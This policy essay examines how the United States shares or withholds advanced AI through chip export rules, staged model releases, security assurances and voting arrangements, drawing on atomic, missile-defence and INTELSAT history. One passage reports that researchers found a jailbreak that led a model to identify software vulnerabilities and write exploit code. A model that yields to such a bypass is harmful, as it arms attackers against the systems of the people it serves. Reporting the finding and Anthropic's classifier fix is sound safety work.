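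The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before it would have applied, Kharon reported. BIS cited industry concerns that the caps would suppress innovation and harm diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe, according to O'Melveny (2025). Countries in the lower tiers escaped the caps but also lost a published statement of what they could buy.

Individual licences and deals took its place. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In December, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a strong chip but not its best, to Chinese customers, with a 25% fee for the US government. Under a January 2026 rule, Commerce reviews applications for such licences case by case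 instead of presuming it will refuse them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of data on AI chip licences in November. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that the US government approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million sought. About 31% of the approved chips were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms.

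Few of these chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Nvidia said that its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, which may partly explain why so few were shipped. These were commercial sales, and China gave up nothing in AI development to get them. But if China had slowed its own programme in exchange for 879,000 chips, it would have received few of them by the summer.

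The November 2026 rule on remote access closes a gap that opened when the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best chips, but they could rent them in data centres in countries such as Singapore. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give companies from China, or any other state under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

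Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, according to outside estimates. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, so 750 of them would need a little over two years to repeat the training. The limit therefore hinders a company that wants to train frontier models much more than one that wants to run a customer-service assistant.

The rule also makes it less certain that a country controls the chips it has bought. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner or operator of a foreign data centre needs American authorisation to provide the restricted access, even with chips it installed earlier. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was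 a service outside its rules, and that a bill to extend its authority has not become law. A company that ignored BIS while courts settled the question would still risk losing future chip supplies.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule makes it harder to smuggle chips to China, but it also steers these countries towards computing power that American companies own and can withdraw.

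### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, which carries out an executive order, is the US government's main attempt to spread American AI abroad. Groups of companies assemble packages of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications, and the government promotes the packages it selects to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), issued in April, offered selected groups priority government advocacy, among other support. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that selected groups also get faster handling of export licences and priority access to federal finance.

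The department received 78 applications and chose 33 groups in November 2026. Selected groups get access to government support but no export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. A second route, due to open on 30 November, will let companies apply with a specific foreign deal and supply only the parts the buyer needs.

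The programme may help a foreign ministry that lacks the expertise to choose chips, a model and security tools separately. Its stated aims are larger markets for American companies and American leadership, so buyers should not expect especially generous terms. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration must use it for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. For example, if Microsoft would have built the same data centre regardless, the programme has given the recipient nothing except perhaps a faster licence.

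### Restricted releases

Buyers with enough money and a reliable connection may still be unable to use the strongest models. Anthropic first shared Mythos with a small group of American organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The EU got access about two months later, according to AI Frontiers. It could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it negotiated for renewed access to Mythos in July.

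In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, Fortune (2026) reported. At first, only government-approved organisations could use it, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government therefore controlled access for American customers as well as foreign ones.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra similarly in September. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. It had judged that Astra might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

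Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes how staged release gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tools. A foreign hospital that is not on the list of trusted users with early access must defend itself with an older model, and it may not know how to qualify. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the process, so that countries apply similar standards without anyone simply imposing them.

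### The suspension of Fable 5

The order that suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came on 12 June, three days after their release. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

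The government's letter gave no details of its concern. The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, as well as users abroad. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

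Whether the jailbreak justified the order is disputed. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is defending its own product, but its claim is specific enough for the government's experts to check. Given a recent clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon, AI Frontiers considers it plausible that officials also wanted to block Americans from using Fable and chose export controls because they were convenient. If so, foreign users lost access because of a mainly domestic dispute.

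The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff for joint research and a large amount of computing power for testing. Foreign users had no part in these negotiations, and the model they got back was somewhat less useful for programming.

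Foreign partners lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks, and so did Americans. Anthropic's older models stayed available, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considers comparable to Fable. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software had to find the affected connections and switch to another model. Foreign partners fared worse with Mythos 5. On 26 June, the government first approved its return only for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still seeking permission for others.

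The economic damage was therefore small, but foreign governments learned that the United States could cut off their access within hours without giving a reason. A longer suspension would have done more damage, especially if other developers had faced the same order.

### Would markets share AI anyway?

The objection that markets would spread AI without an agreement rests largely on open-weight models. AI Frontiers describes these models as only months behind the frontier and notes that many businesses prefer cheaper Chinese models because they are good enough for the task. Anthropic's tests of Moonshot's Kimi models, whose weights are public, support this in one narrow case.

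Open-weight models also give a recipient something to fall back on if it leaves a deal or the provider cuts it off. The better these models are, the less the provider can demand for access to its own. For example, a country would gain little by giving up its own AI programme in exchange for a model six months ahead of open-weight models.

For some uses, though, being a few months behind matters a great deal. A bank that defends itself with an older model may miss weaknesses that an attacker with the newest one can find. If the developer or the US government restricts the newest model, the bank can't simply buy access to it. The fallback of using open-weight models could also get worse, because the companies that publish the weights, many of them Chinese, can stop at any time.

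Downloading weights is also much cheaper than running them. Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and an H200 chip has 141. One copy needs eight chips, in a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars and can draw about ten kilowatts. A government office with daily power cuts cannot run one reliably, and in the five countries under the new licence rule, a local company may need American permission to buy the chips.

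Users can avoid this cost by renting access to an open model in someone else's data centre. They still need an internet connection, a suitable device and a means of payment. Dennis and colleagues point out that many phones cannot run AI applications efficiently. Hundreds of millions of people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home.

The objection is therefore much stronger for a software company in Nairobi that needs a good general model than for a village clinic without electricity or a government that wants the best cyber defences. Subsidising ordinary chatbots in cities that already have them would largely duplicate what the market provides. Providing electricity, internet connections and local computing power would reach people whom the market serves badly. Access to restricted models requires a political agreement.

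### Dependence and coercion

The Fable order made dependence on foreign models a political issue in Europe. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the shutdown as a step towards normalising sudden cut-offs of foreign services.

The damage from a cut-off depends on what alternatives exist and how hard it is to switch to them. An office that uses AI to draft letters can change models in an afternoon, but a tax authority that has tested and approved thousands of automated decisions with one model might need months to do the same with another. AI Frontiers notes that European public administrations have not yet integrated American models deeply, which is partly why the June suspension did so little damage. A similar order in five years could be much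 more damaging, even if the best open model were still only months behind.

Dependence also makes coercion possible. Dennis and colleagues worry that powerful states could use access to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. The Fable order was not coercion of this kind, since the US government asked nothing of the foreign users it cut off. But the European Commission seemed to expect such pressure. As it prepared for technology talks with the United States, its spokesman said the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

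The threat is clearer in chip policy, where the Commerce Department has said that it may use import restrictions and blacklists against countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. But every bargain that exchanges access for safety rules, including Chips for Peace, also puts pressure on the recipient. Such a bargain is easier to defend if the recipient agreed to the conditions beforehand and knows what would make it lose access, neither of which was true of the Fable order.

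Many proposed remedies are meant to make cut-offs harmful to the provider as well. AI Frontiers proposes that Europe build data centres that American developers need. Developers are clearly short of compute, since Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. If a quarter of a developer's capacity were in Europe, a cut-off order from Washington that angered European governments could endanger the developer's business everywhere. The developer would then lobby against the order, though Washington might issue it anyway. European data centres would probably also run on American chips, which would leave Europe exposed to new US export rules.

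Middle powers could also act together. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential goods to the chip industry, and Britain has much of the world's capacity for testing AI models. A joint threat to withhold these goods and services would be serious, but the Netherlands and Taiwan would risk their own exports, and Taiwan would also risk American military protection. Joint purchasing is less risky and might win better terms from developers, but it offers no protection against a government order to cut off access.

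Building a European frontier model would remove much of Europe's dependence, but at enormous cost. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Frontiers nevertheless recommends that Europe invest in its own models while building closer ties with American companies.

A smaller country can protect itself more cheaply by keeping an open-weight model on domestic servers and regularly testing whether its essential services can run on that model. If the provider cut off access, those services would get worse but keep working. The servers must have enough capacity for the whole workload, because a fallback that can handle only a tenth of a tax authority's cases would leave the provider with most of its leverage.

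## Sharing security benefits

Governments that fear a rival with better AI may want security more than money or access. An open-weight fallback can keep a tax office running after access is cut off, but it can't protect a country from such a rival. The security benefits in *Sharing the AI Windfall* fall into three kinds. Protection is a promise to defend the recipient. Defensive technology helps the recipient defend itself against cyberattacks, missiles or engineered diseases. An assurance is a promise not to build certain capabilities, or not to use them against the recipient.

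These offers suit different recipients. Taiwan wants protection from China. China has no use for American protection, because the power it fears most is the United States, but it might value an American assurance. Both might want defensive technology.

### Protection

Countries often develop weapons because they doubt that anyone else will defend them. South Korea gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure, while American troops stayed to defend it. A middle power might similarly drop its plans for military AI, or for its own frontier model, if a leading state promised to respond to any AI-enabled attack on it. Justen also suggests exchanging protection for other kinds of help. For example, Taiwan could get stronger protection in return for secure chip supplies and tighter export controls against competitors.

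The recipient can check the treaty's terms and the number of troops deployed, but not how the provider would behave in a war. Even NATO's mutual defence clause obliges each member only to take "such action as it deems necessary". Stationing the provider's soldiers in the recipient's country makes the promise more believable, because an attack would probably kill some of them and the provider would then find it hard to stay out. However, a cyberattack could shut down the recipient's power grid without harming any of them. If nobody could prove who launched it, the provider could claim that its promise did not apply.

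Advanced AI might make protection either more or less reliable. A provider with much better weapons could defend an ally at less risk to itself, but it might also need the ally's bases and chip factories less.

### Defensive technology

A state may develop advanced AI because it expects others to attack it with theirs. If the leading state supplied tools that repaired software, detected missile launches or designed vaccines quickly, the recipient would have less need to build its own models for this work. Justen imagines the United States offering rivals narrow defensive models in exchange for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal model weights. Some of this sharing would also protect the provider directly, since a terrorist's engineered virus could spread from the recipient's country to the provider's.

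A recipient can only partly test such tools. Suppose a model finds 990 of the 1,000 serious flaws in a country's power grid. The country's engineers can confirm the 990 repairs, but they don't know about the other ten. The model might have missed them, or the provider might have trained it to ignore flaws that the provider's spies could use. A second model could check the first, but only if it were about as capable, and the recipient may have agreed not to build one. Vaccines are easier to test, at least against diseases that already exist.

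The closest example so far is the EU's access to Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in 2026. The EU gave up no AI development in return, and the US government showed with its June order that it did not consider itself bound to let allies keep such access. But any flaws that European engineers had already fixed stayed fixed. A recipient whose access can be revoked can therefore keep part of the security benefit by fixing flaws quickly, although new software will contain new flaws.

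Defensive technology can also threaten other states. Nuclear states deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack. Suppose a state has 1,000 nuclear warheads, and its rival builds a missile shield that can stop 90 of them. The shield is almost useless against a full attack, since 910 warheads would get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the state can fire back only 100, and only 10 would get through. This might tempt the rival to strike first in a crisis.

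Giving both sides the shield doesn't solve this problem. Each could then strike first and face only ten warheads in return, so each would have more reason to fear the other. Two shields are much safer if both sides first get rid of most of their missiles, because then neither has enough to destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack.

Other defences carry similar risks. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. A government that has vaccinated its population against an engineered disease could release the disease at less risk to itself. Sharing the vaccine with everyone removes that danger, but a cyber model is much harder to share safely because recipients could also use it to attack.

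### Assurances

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they do not attack American AI development out of fear. This assurance could also give rivals less reason to race, since a government that expects to survive an American lead has less need to match it.

One assurance might be that American AI systems cannot design certain weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Developers would have to remove these abilities deliberately, because they may appear unintentionally as models become more capable in general. Another assurance might be that the systems would refuse to use such abilities even if they had them and a government ordered it. No developer can yet make models refuse reliably, and a government with the weights could undo the training.

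Before relying fully on such an assurance, a rival would have to verify that the systems it can inspect lack the dangerous ability or inclination, and that no secret systems exist. The second is especially hard to verify because it might require tracking large amounts of compute throughout the United States. A foreign government also can't expect to learn much from American public debate, because US law allows the Defense Department to keep some weapons programmes secret from all but a handful of members of Congress.

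Harmless systems could also contribute to weapons indirectly. A model that refuses to design missiles might still invent a sensor that makes them more accurate, or help build a successor that will design them. A ban broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful research.

A promise not to build a capability protects the recipient more than a promise not to use it. The recipient may have months of warning while the provider builds the capability, but may have none if the provider already has it and decides to use it.

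Patell and Guest describe private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, since a government that plans to break its word can give them as easily as an honest one. But they argue that an assurance can be useful without removing every doubt. China may be unsure whether AI can give the United States a decisive advantage, or whether Washington would want to use it to destroy another state. A modest increase in China's confidence might therefore be enough to prevent a war, though China would probably demand much more before giving up its own programme.

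### Anglo-American atomic cooperation

In 1941 Britain became the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, opposed leaving the work to the Americans because he thought whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant "should be able to dictate terms to the rest of the ...", according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. British officials believed they were ahead and showed little interest when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later, the American project had grown rapidly, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The Americans were now reluctant to let British scientists join.

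Roosevelt and Churchill promised in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) that neither the United States nor Britain would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. The consent requirement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, which is power-sharing in Justen's terms.

The agreement promised much less about sharing technology. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully. But the two countries would share information about designing and operating large plants, which Britain would need to make its own bombs, only if it helped finish the wartime project quickly. The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

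In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill went further, agreeing that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, the United States could no longer end the cooperation alone. But Roosevelt told no member of his government about the document, Brown writes, and after his death the responsible American officials had no authenticated text. The Secretary of War had to ask Britain for a copy. In his covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill explained that a special section of the Air Ministry had photographed the document and a trusted officer had flown the photograph out.

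After Japan surrendered, the Americans stopped supplying information until the governments agreed new terms. In November 1945, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department history, American negotiators doubted that they should help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also objected that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, where it might disrupt talks on international control of atomic energy.

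In April 1946 Truman told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that he would not have signed the memorandum if he had thought it covered help with building plants. Attlee replied in June that Britain had joined the American project expecting to share its results, and had concentrated at home on radar and jet engines. Truman's memoir, *Control of Atomic Weapons*, describes both messages. Attlee's complaint seems partly justified, although Britain could hardly have built the plants during the war anyway.

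Congress then removed most of the president's discretion. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, or McMahon Act, prohibited exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government. An American who passed on restricted data to benefit another country could go to prison for up to twenty years. International agreements could override the Act only if the United States made them after it became law and the Senate or Congress approved them, and the secret wartime agreements met neither condition.

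Churchill made the Quebec Agreement public in April 1954. According to Hansard (1954), he told Parliament that Senator McMahon had said there would have been no Act if Congress had seen the agreement. Churchill had shown it to McMahon in January 1952, according to Hansard's report of a later exchange. McMahon had died before Churchill's disclosure. In public he had made the weaker statement that his committee had not known of the agreements and that Congress might now reconsider. Secrecy clearly hurt Britain, but publishing the agreement might not have saved the cooperation, because Truman had refused to share plant designs more than three months before he signed the Act.

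Britain's complaints achieved little. In June 1947, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told the American ambassador that many in Britain thought the United States had not observed the wartime agreements. The ambassador answered that legislation bound his government, according to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (1947).

Uranium gave Britain more leverage. From July 1946 it received half of all new ore and built up stocks it did not yet need, while the American programme ran short. Under an arrangement made in January 1948, Britain let the United States have most of the ore and gave up the Quebec Agreement, including its veto. In return, Britain received information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson admits that the United States shared less than Britain wanted.

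Britain also built its own bomb. A small group of ministers secretly decided to do so in January 1947, and Britain tested the bomb in October 1952. Close cooperation resumed only with the Mutual Defense Agreement of 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Washington. Britain thus regained the promised benefit after showing that it could build a bomb without it. It could do so because its scientists had worked on the wartime project and it still had a large industrial base. A country that closed its AI laboratories in exchange for American protection might lose the engineers it would need to start again.

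### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev feared that the shield would let the United States strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. When they met in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. In a letter the following July, Reagan proposed a treaty that would require either side to offer a plan for sharing the benefits of missile defence before deploying it.

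Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik in October 1986. By then both wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and Reagan welcomed Gorbachev's focus on ballistic missiles, according to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) in the National Security Archive. Reagan wanted to eliminate these missiles and keep a shared shield as insurance against cheating. This would avoid much of the danger of two shields facing two large arsenals, provided that the missiles were eliminated before the shield was deployed.

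Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share oil-drilling technology. He had good reasons to doubt the offer. The shield did not exist, and Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could deploy it, so a later president and Congress would have to hand over some of the country's most valuable military technology. Sharing it would also show Soviet engineers how the shield worked and therefore how to defeat it, which would have given American commanders a strong reason to object. China could have similar doubts today if a government that restricts Chinese access to chips promised to share frontier models later.

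Gorbachev asked that both sides immediately confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs, later argued that the limits would have done little harm to the research, which was still at an early stage. If he was right, Reagan protected tests he did not yet need and lost a chance at very large cuts in nuclear arsenals.

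Gorbachev was in a much stronger position than Attlee because he had given up nothing in advance. The Soviet Union kept its missiles and could have added warheads and decoys if the Americans had built a shield. In 1987 it agreed to a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles without first settling the dispute over SDI. The United States never built the shield Reagan had imagined, so we don't know whether it would have shared one.

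### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The missiles were on its territory, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly in exchange for fuel for its power stations and American money to dismantle the missiles. It also wanted security commitments, which Russia, the United States and Britain gave in a memorandum signed in Budapest on 5 December 1994.

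The memorandum contains six commitments. Most of them repeat obligations that the three states already had under the UN Charter and other agreements.

| Commitment to Ukraine | What it required of the United States and Britain if Russia attacked |
|---|---|
| To respect "the Independence and Sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine" | To respect the borders themselves |
| To "refrain from the threat or use of force" against its territory or independence | Not to attack Ukraine |
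| To refrain from economic coercion | Not to coerce Ukraine |
| To "seek immediate United Nations Security Council action" if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", or the threat of it | To go to the Council, but only in a nuclear case |
| Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear state | Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine |
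| To "consult" if questions arose about these commitments | To hold talks |

None of this obliged anyone to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a military commitment like the one to NATO members. The US Senate did not vote on the memorandum as a treaty. As a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia could veto any action against itself.

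Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russian troops seized Crimea in early 2014, after protests drove out Ukraine's pro-Russian president, and Russia annexed it in March. Ukraine invoked the right to consultations, but the Russian foreign minister did not attend a meeting with the other signatories in Paris. Russia argued that it had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, but the first two commitments contradict this. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, and the United States and Britain responded mainly with sanctions and limited aid.

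On 19 February 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, President Volodymyr Zelensky called for consultations again. He warned that if they failed, Ukraine would have the right to doubt the whole 1994 bargain. Russia invaded on 24 February and vetoed another resolution the next day. The United States and Britain then sent large quantities of weapons, but the memorandum did not require them to, and they could stop at any time.

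It is unclear whether keeping the warheads would have made Ukraine safer. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed a nuclear deterrent against Russia. But it would have had to gain control of the weapons and pay to maintain them while Russia and the United States pressed it to give them up. It might also have faced sanctions or an earlier Russian attack.

Ukraine could have asked for more in return for giving up its nuclear weapons. The Budapest Memorandum set no penalty for breaking it and did not commit the other signatories to supply arms if Russia attacked. By 2014 Ukraine could not take back the warheads, and building new ones would have taken years and lost it the support of the countries it depended on. It has since sought NATO membership or a binding promise of defence.

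## Sharing decisions over AI development

An agreement to share decisions about AI could let a foreign government stop an American company from training a model, or it could give that government no real influence. The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine a right to consultations, but the Russian foreign minister stayed away from them in 2014. How much influence an AI agreement gives the recipient depends on what the provider must do when the recipient objects.

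### From briefings to vetoes

*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists several roles that the US government could offer other countries, from receiving regular updates on American AI development to having rights over decisions about building and deploying models. To compare them, suppose an American developer plans to train a model that will be very good at finding flaws in banking software, and Brazil fears attacks on its banks.

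| Brazil's seat | What Brazil can do | What the developer must do if Brazil objects |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Learn about the model early and warn its banks | Nothing |
| Advisory group | Argue for a delay before the decision | Listen |
| Hand in designing tests | Add a test that uses Brazilian banking software | Run the test, and stop only if a failure blocks release |
| Vote on training or deployment | Help to defeat the plan | Stop if enough other members object |
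| Veto | Defeat the plan alone | Stop |

Benefit-sharing becomes power-sharing when the developer has to change important plans against its will. Helping to design tests can be either. Suppose Brazil helps design a test. The developer could run it, get a bad result and release the model anyway. But if a failed test blocks release, whoever sets the pass mark has a veto over one aspect of the model. Brazil should therefore care less about writing the questions than about who decides what counts as a failure and who can waive the result.

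Even a briefing can be valuable. Three months' notice might give Brazilian banks time to fix their worst flaws. A very detailed briefing could also shift the balance of power without giving Brazil any say, because Brazilian engineers could use what they learned about training methods to build their own model.

By the time members vote on whether to deploy a model, the developer can already use it internally and a spy can steal it. A vote on whether to train the model comes before those risks arise, but members must then judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

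Giving members a veto also means that the default stands when they disagree. If the developer needs their consent to run a model, the model stays off until they agree. But if the developer can run the model until members order a shutdown, disagreement keeps it running, and the developer's own government could veto the shutdown. Members who worry about accidents would do better with a licence that expires every six months unless members renew it than with a right to order shutdowns.

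A veto does not entitle its holder to anything else. Britain had a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, but this did not get it the plant designs it wanted. If Brazil had a veto over an AI developer's decisions, it could try to trade its consent for access to the model, but this would only work if the developer needed that consent badly.

### When a vote is worth nothing

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose a joint project has three members, A with 52 votes and B and C with 24 each. If a simple majority decides, A wins every vote alone, and B and C can never change a result even though together they hold almost half the votes.

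The Shapley-Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures this kind of influence. If members back a proposal one at a time, at some point one member's votes turn a losing group into a winning one. A member's index is the share of all possible orderings of the members in which its votes do this.

Three members can join a coalition in six orders. Under a two-thirds rule, A's 52 votes are not enough, but A and either partner have 76. If A joins first, whoever joins second completes the majority, so B does this in one order and C in another. A completes it in the other four orders, because B and C have only 48 votes together. The index is therefore 4/6 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A can block any proposal but needs B or C to pass one.

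If a proposal needs 80% of the vote to pass, A and one partner still fall short. All three members must then agree, so each has a veto and an index of 1/3.

| Votes of A, B and C | Votes needed | Index of A, B and C | Who has a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 24, 24 | More than half | 1, 0, 0 | A, which also decides alone |
| 52, 24, 24 | Two-thirds | 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 | A |
| 52, 24, 24 | 80% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | All three |
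| 49, 26, 25 | More than half | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Nobody |

In the last row, A has only three fewer votes than before, but any two members can now outvote the third. A small country negotiating over a joint AI project might therefore gain more from a higher voting threshold, or from reducing the largest member's share to just below half of the votes, than from several extra votes of its own.

The index treats every order as equally likely, but in real politics some orders are more likely than others. If B depends on A's army for its defence, B will rarely vote against A, and C's vote will matter less than the index suggests. The index also assumes that A obeys the result. If the project's only data centre is on A's territory, A may be able to ignore a vote it has lost.

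Higher thresholds also have drawbacks. When every member has a veto, one of them can hold up a harmless project until the others pay it to agree. Delay may be acceptable before a training run, but it's dangerous if members must agree quickly on how to respond to a stolen model.

### INTELSAT

The United States once gave other countries a real vote over a technology in which it led. It did so through INTELSAT, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, a consortium of states that owned the first global communications satellite system. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

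In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build the system alone. But President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and more influence in developing countries. His government expected that, without intervention, the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly that served mainly rich countries. A 1962 law therefore created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a global system together with other nations. Telecommunications companies and the general public each owned half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

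The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Each member invested capital and paid for its use of the satellites. In return, each member received service, a share of the profits, and free access to the project's inventions and technical data. Members could also own ground stations, and each member's companies could win contracts in proportion to its investment if their price and quality were competitive. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

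Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. New members could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. MacAskill and Hadshar put the resulting American minimum at 50.5%, always more than everyone else combined. (A 17% cut would actually take 60.1% down to 49.9%, so the starting share was probably closer to 61%.)

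Fourteen kinds of important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5%. The other non-European members, Canada, Japan and Australia, had only 8.5% together, so the United States needed some European support. But if members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, needed only the American votes plus 8.5%, so the United States could go ahead with the support of those three countries alone.

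The Shapley-Shubik index shows how much this deadline mattered. Suppose the Europeans, with about 31% of the votes, acted as one bloc, as they had in the negotiations, and Canada, Japan and Australia acted as another. At first, an important decision could pass only if both the United States and Europe supported it, so each had an index of 1/2 and the other bloc had 0. After 60 days, the index rose to 4/6 for the United States, fell to 1/6 for Europe and rose to 1/6 for the other bloc. Europe therefore lost two-thirds of its formal power over a budget if it let the 60 days pass.

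In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. They may have kept negotiating until everyone was satisfied, or the smaller members may have seen little point in opposing a country that could usually win.

The American share fell sharply under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973. These capped it at 40%, however much the United States used the satellites, and moved management from COMSAT to INTELSAT by 1979. The United States had promised in 1964 to negotiate new terms in exchange for getting favourable interim terms quickly. Everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. The United States also cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and suited developing countries because they worked with cheap ground stations.

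INTELSAT was a success for its members. It reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

America's allies still had limited influence. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology, so they took the best terms they could get. American export rules also stopped INTELSAT from getting some of the technical information used in military satellites.

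### A consortium for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that an international project to build AGI could borrow features from INTELSAT. The United States would hold the most votes, but important decisions would need a supermajority. A few allies would negotiate first and settle for interim terms, since a global treaty might take too long. Private companies would do the technical work under contract. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that such a project is desirable, or that INTELSAT is clearly a better model than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN.

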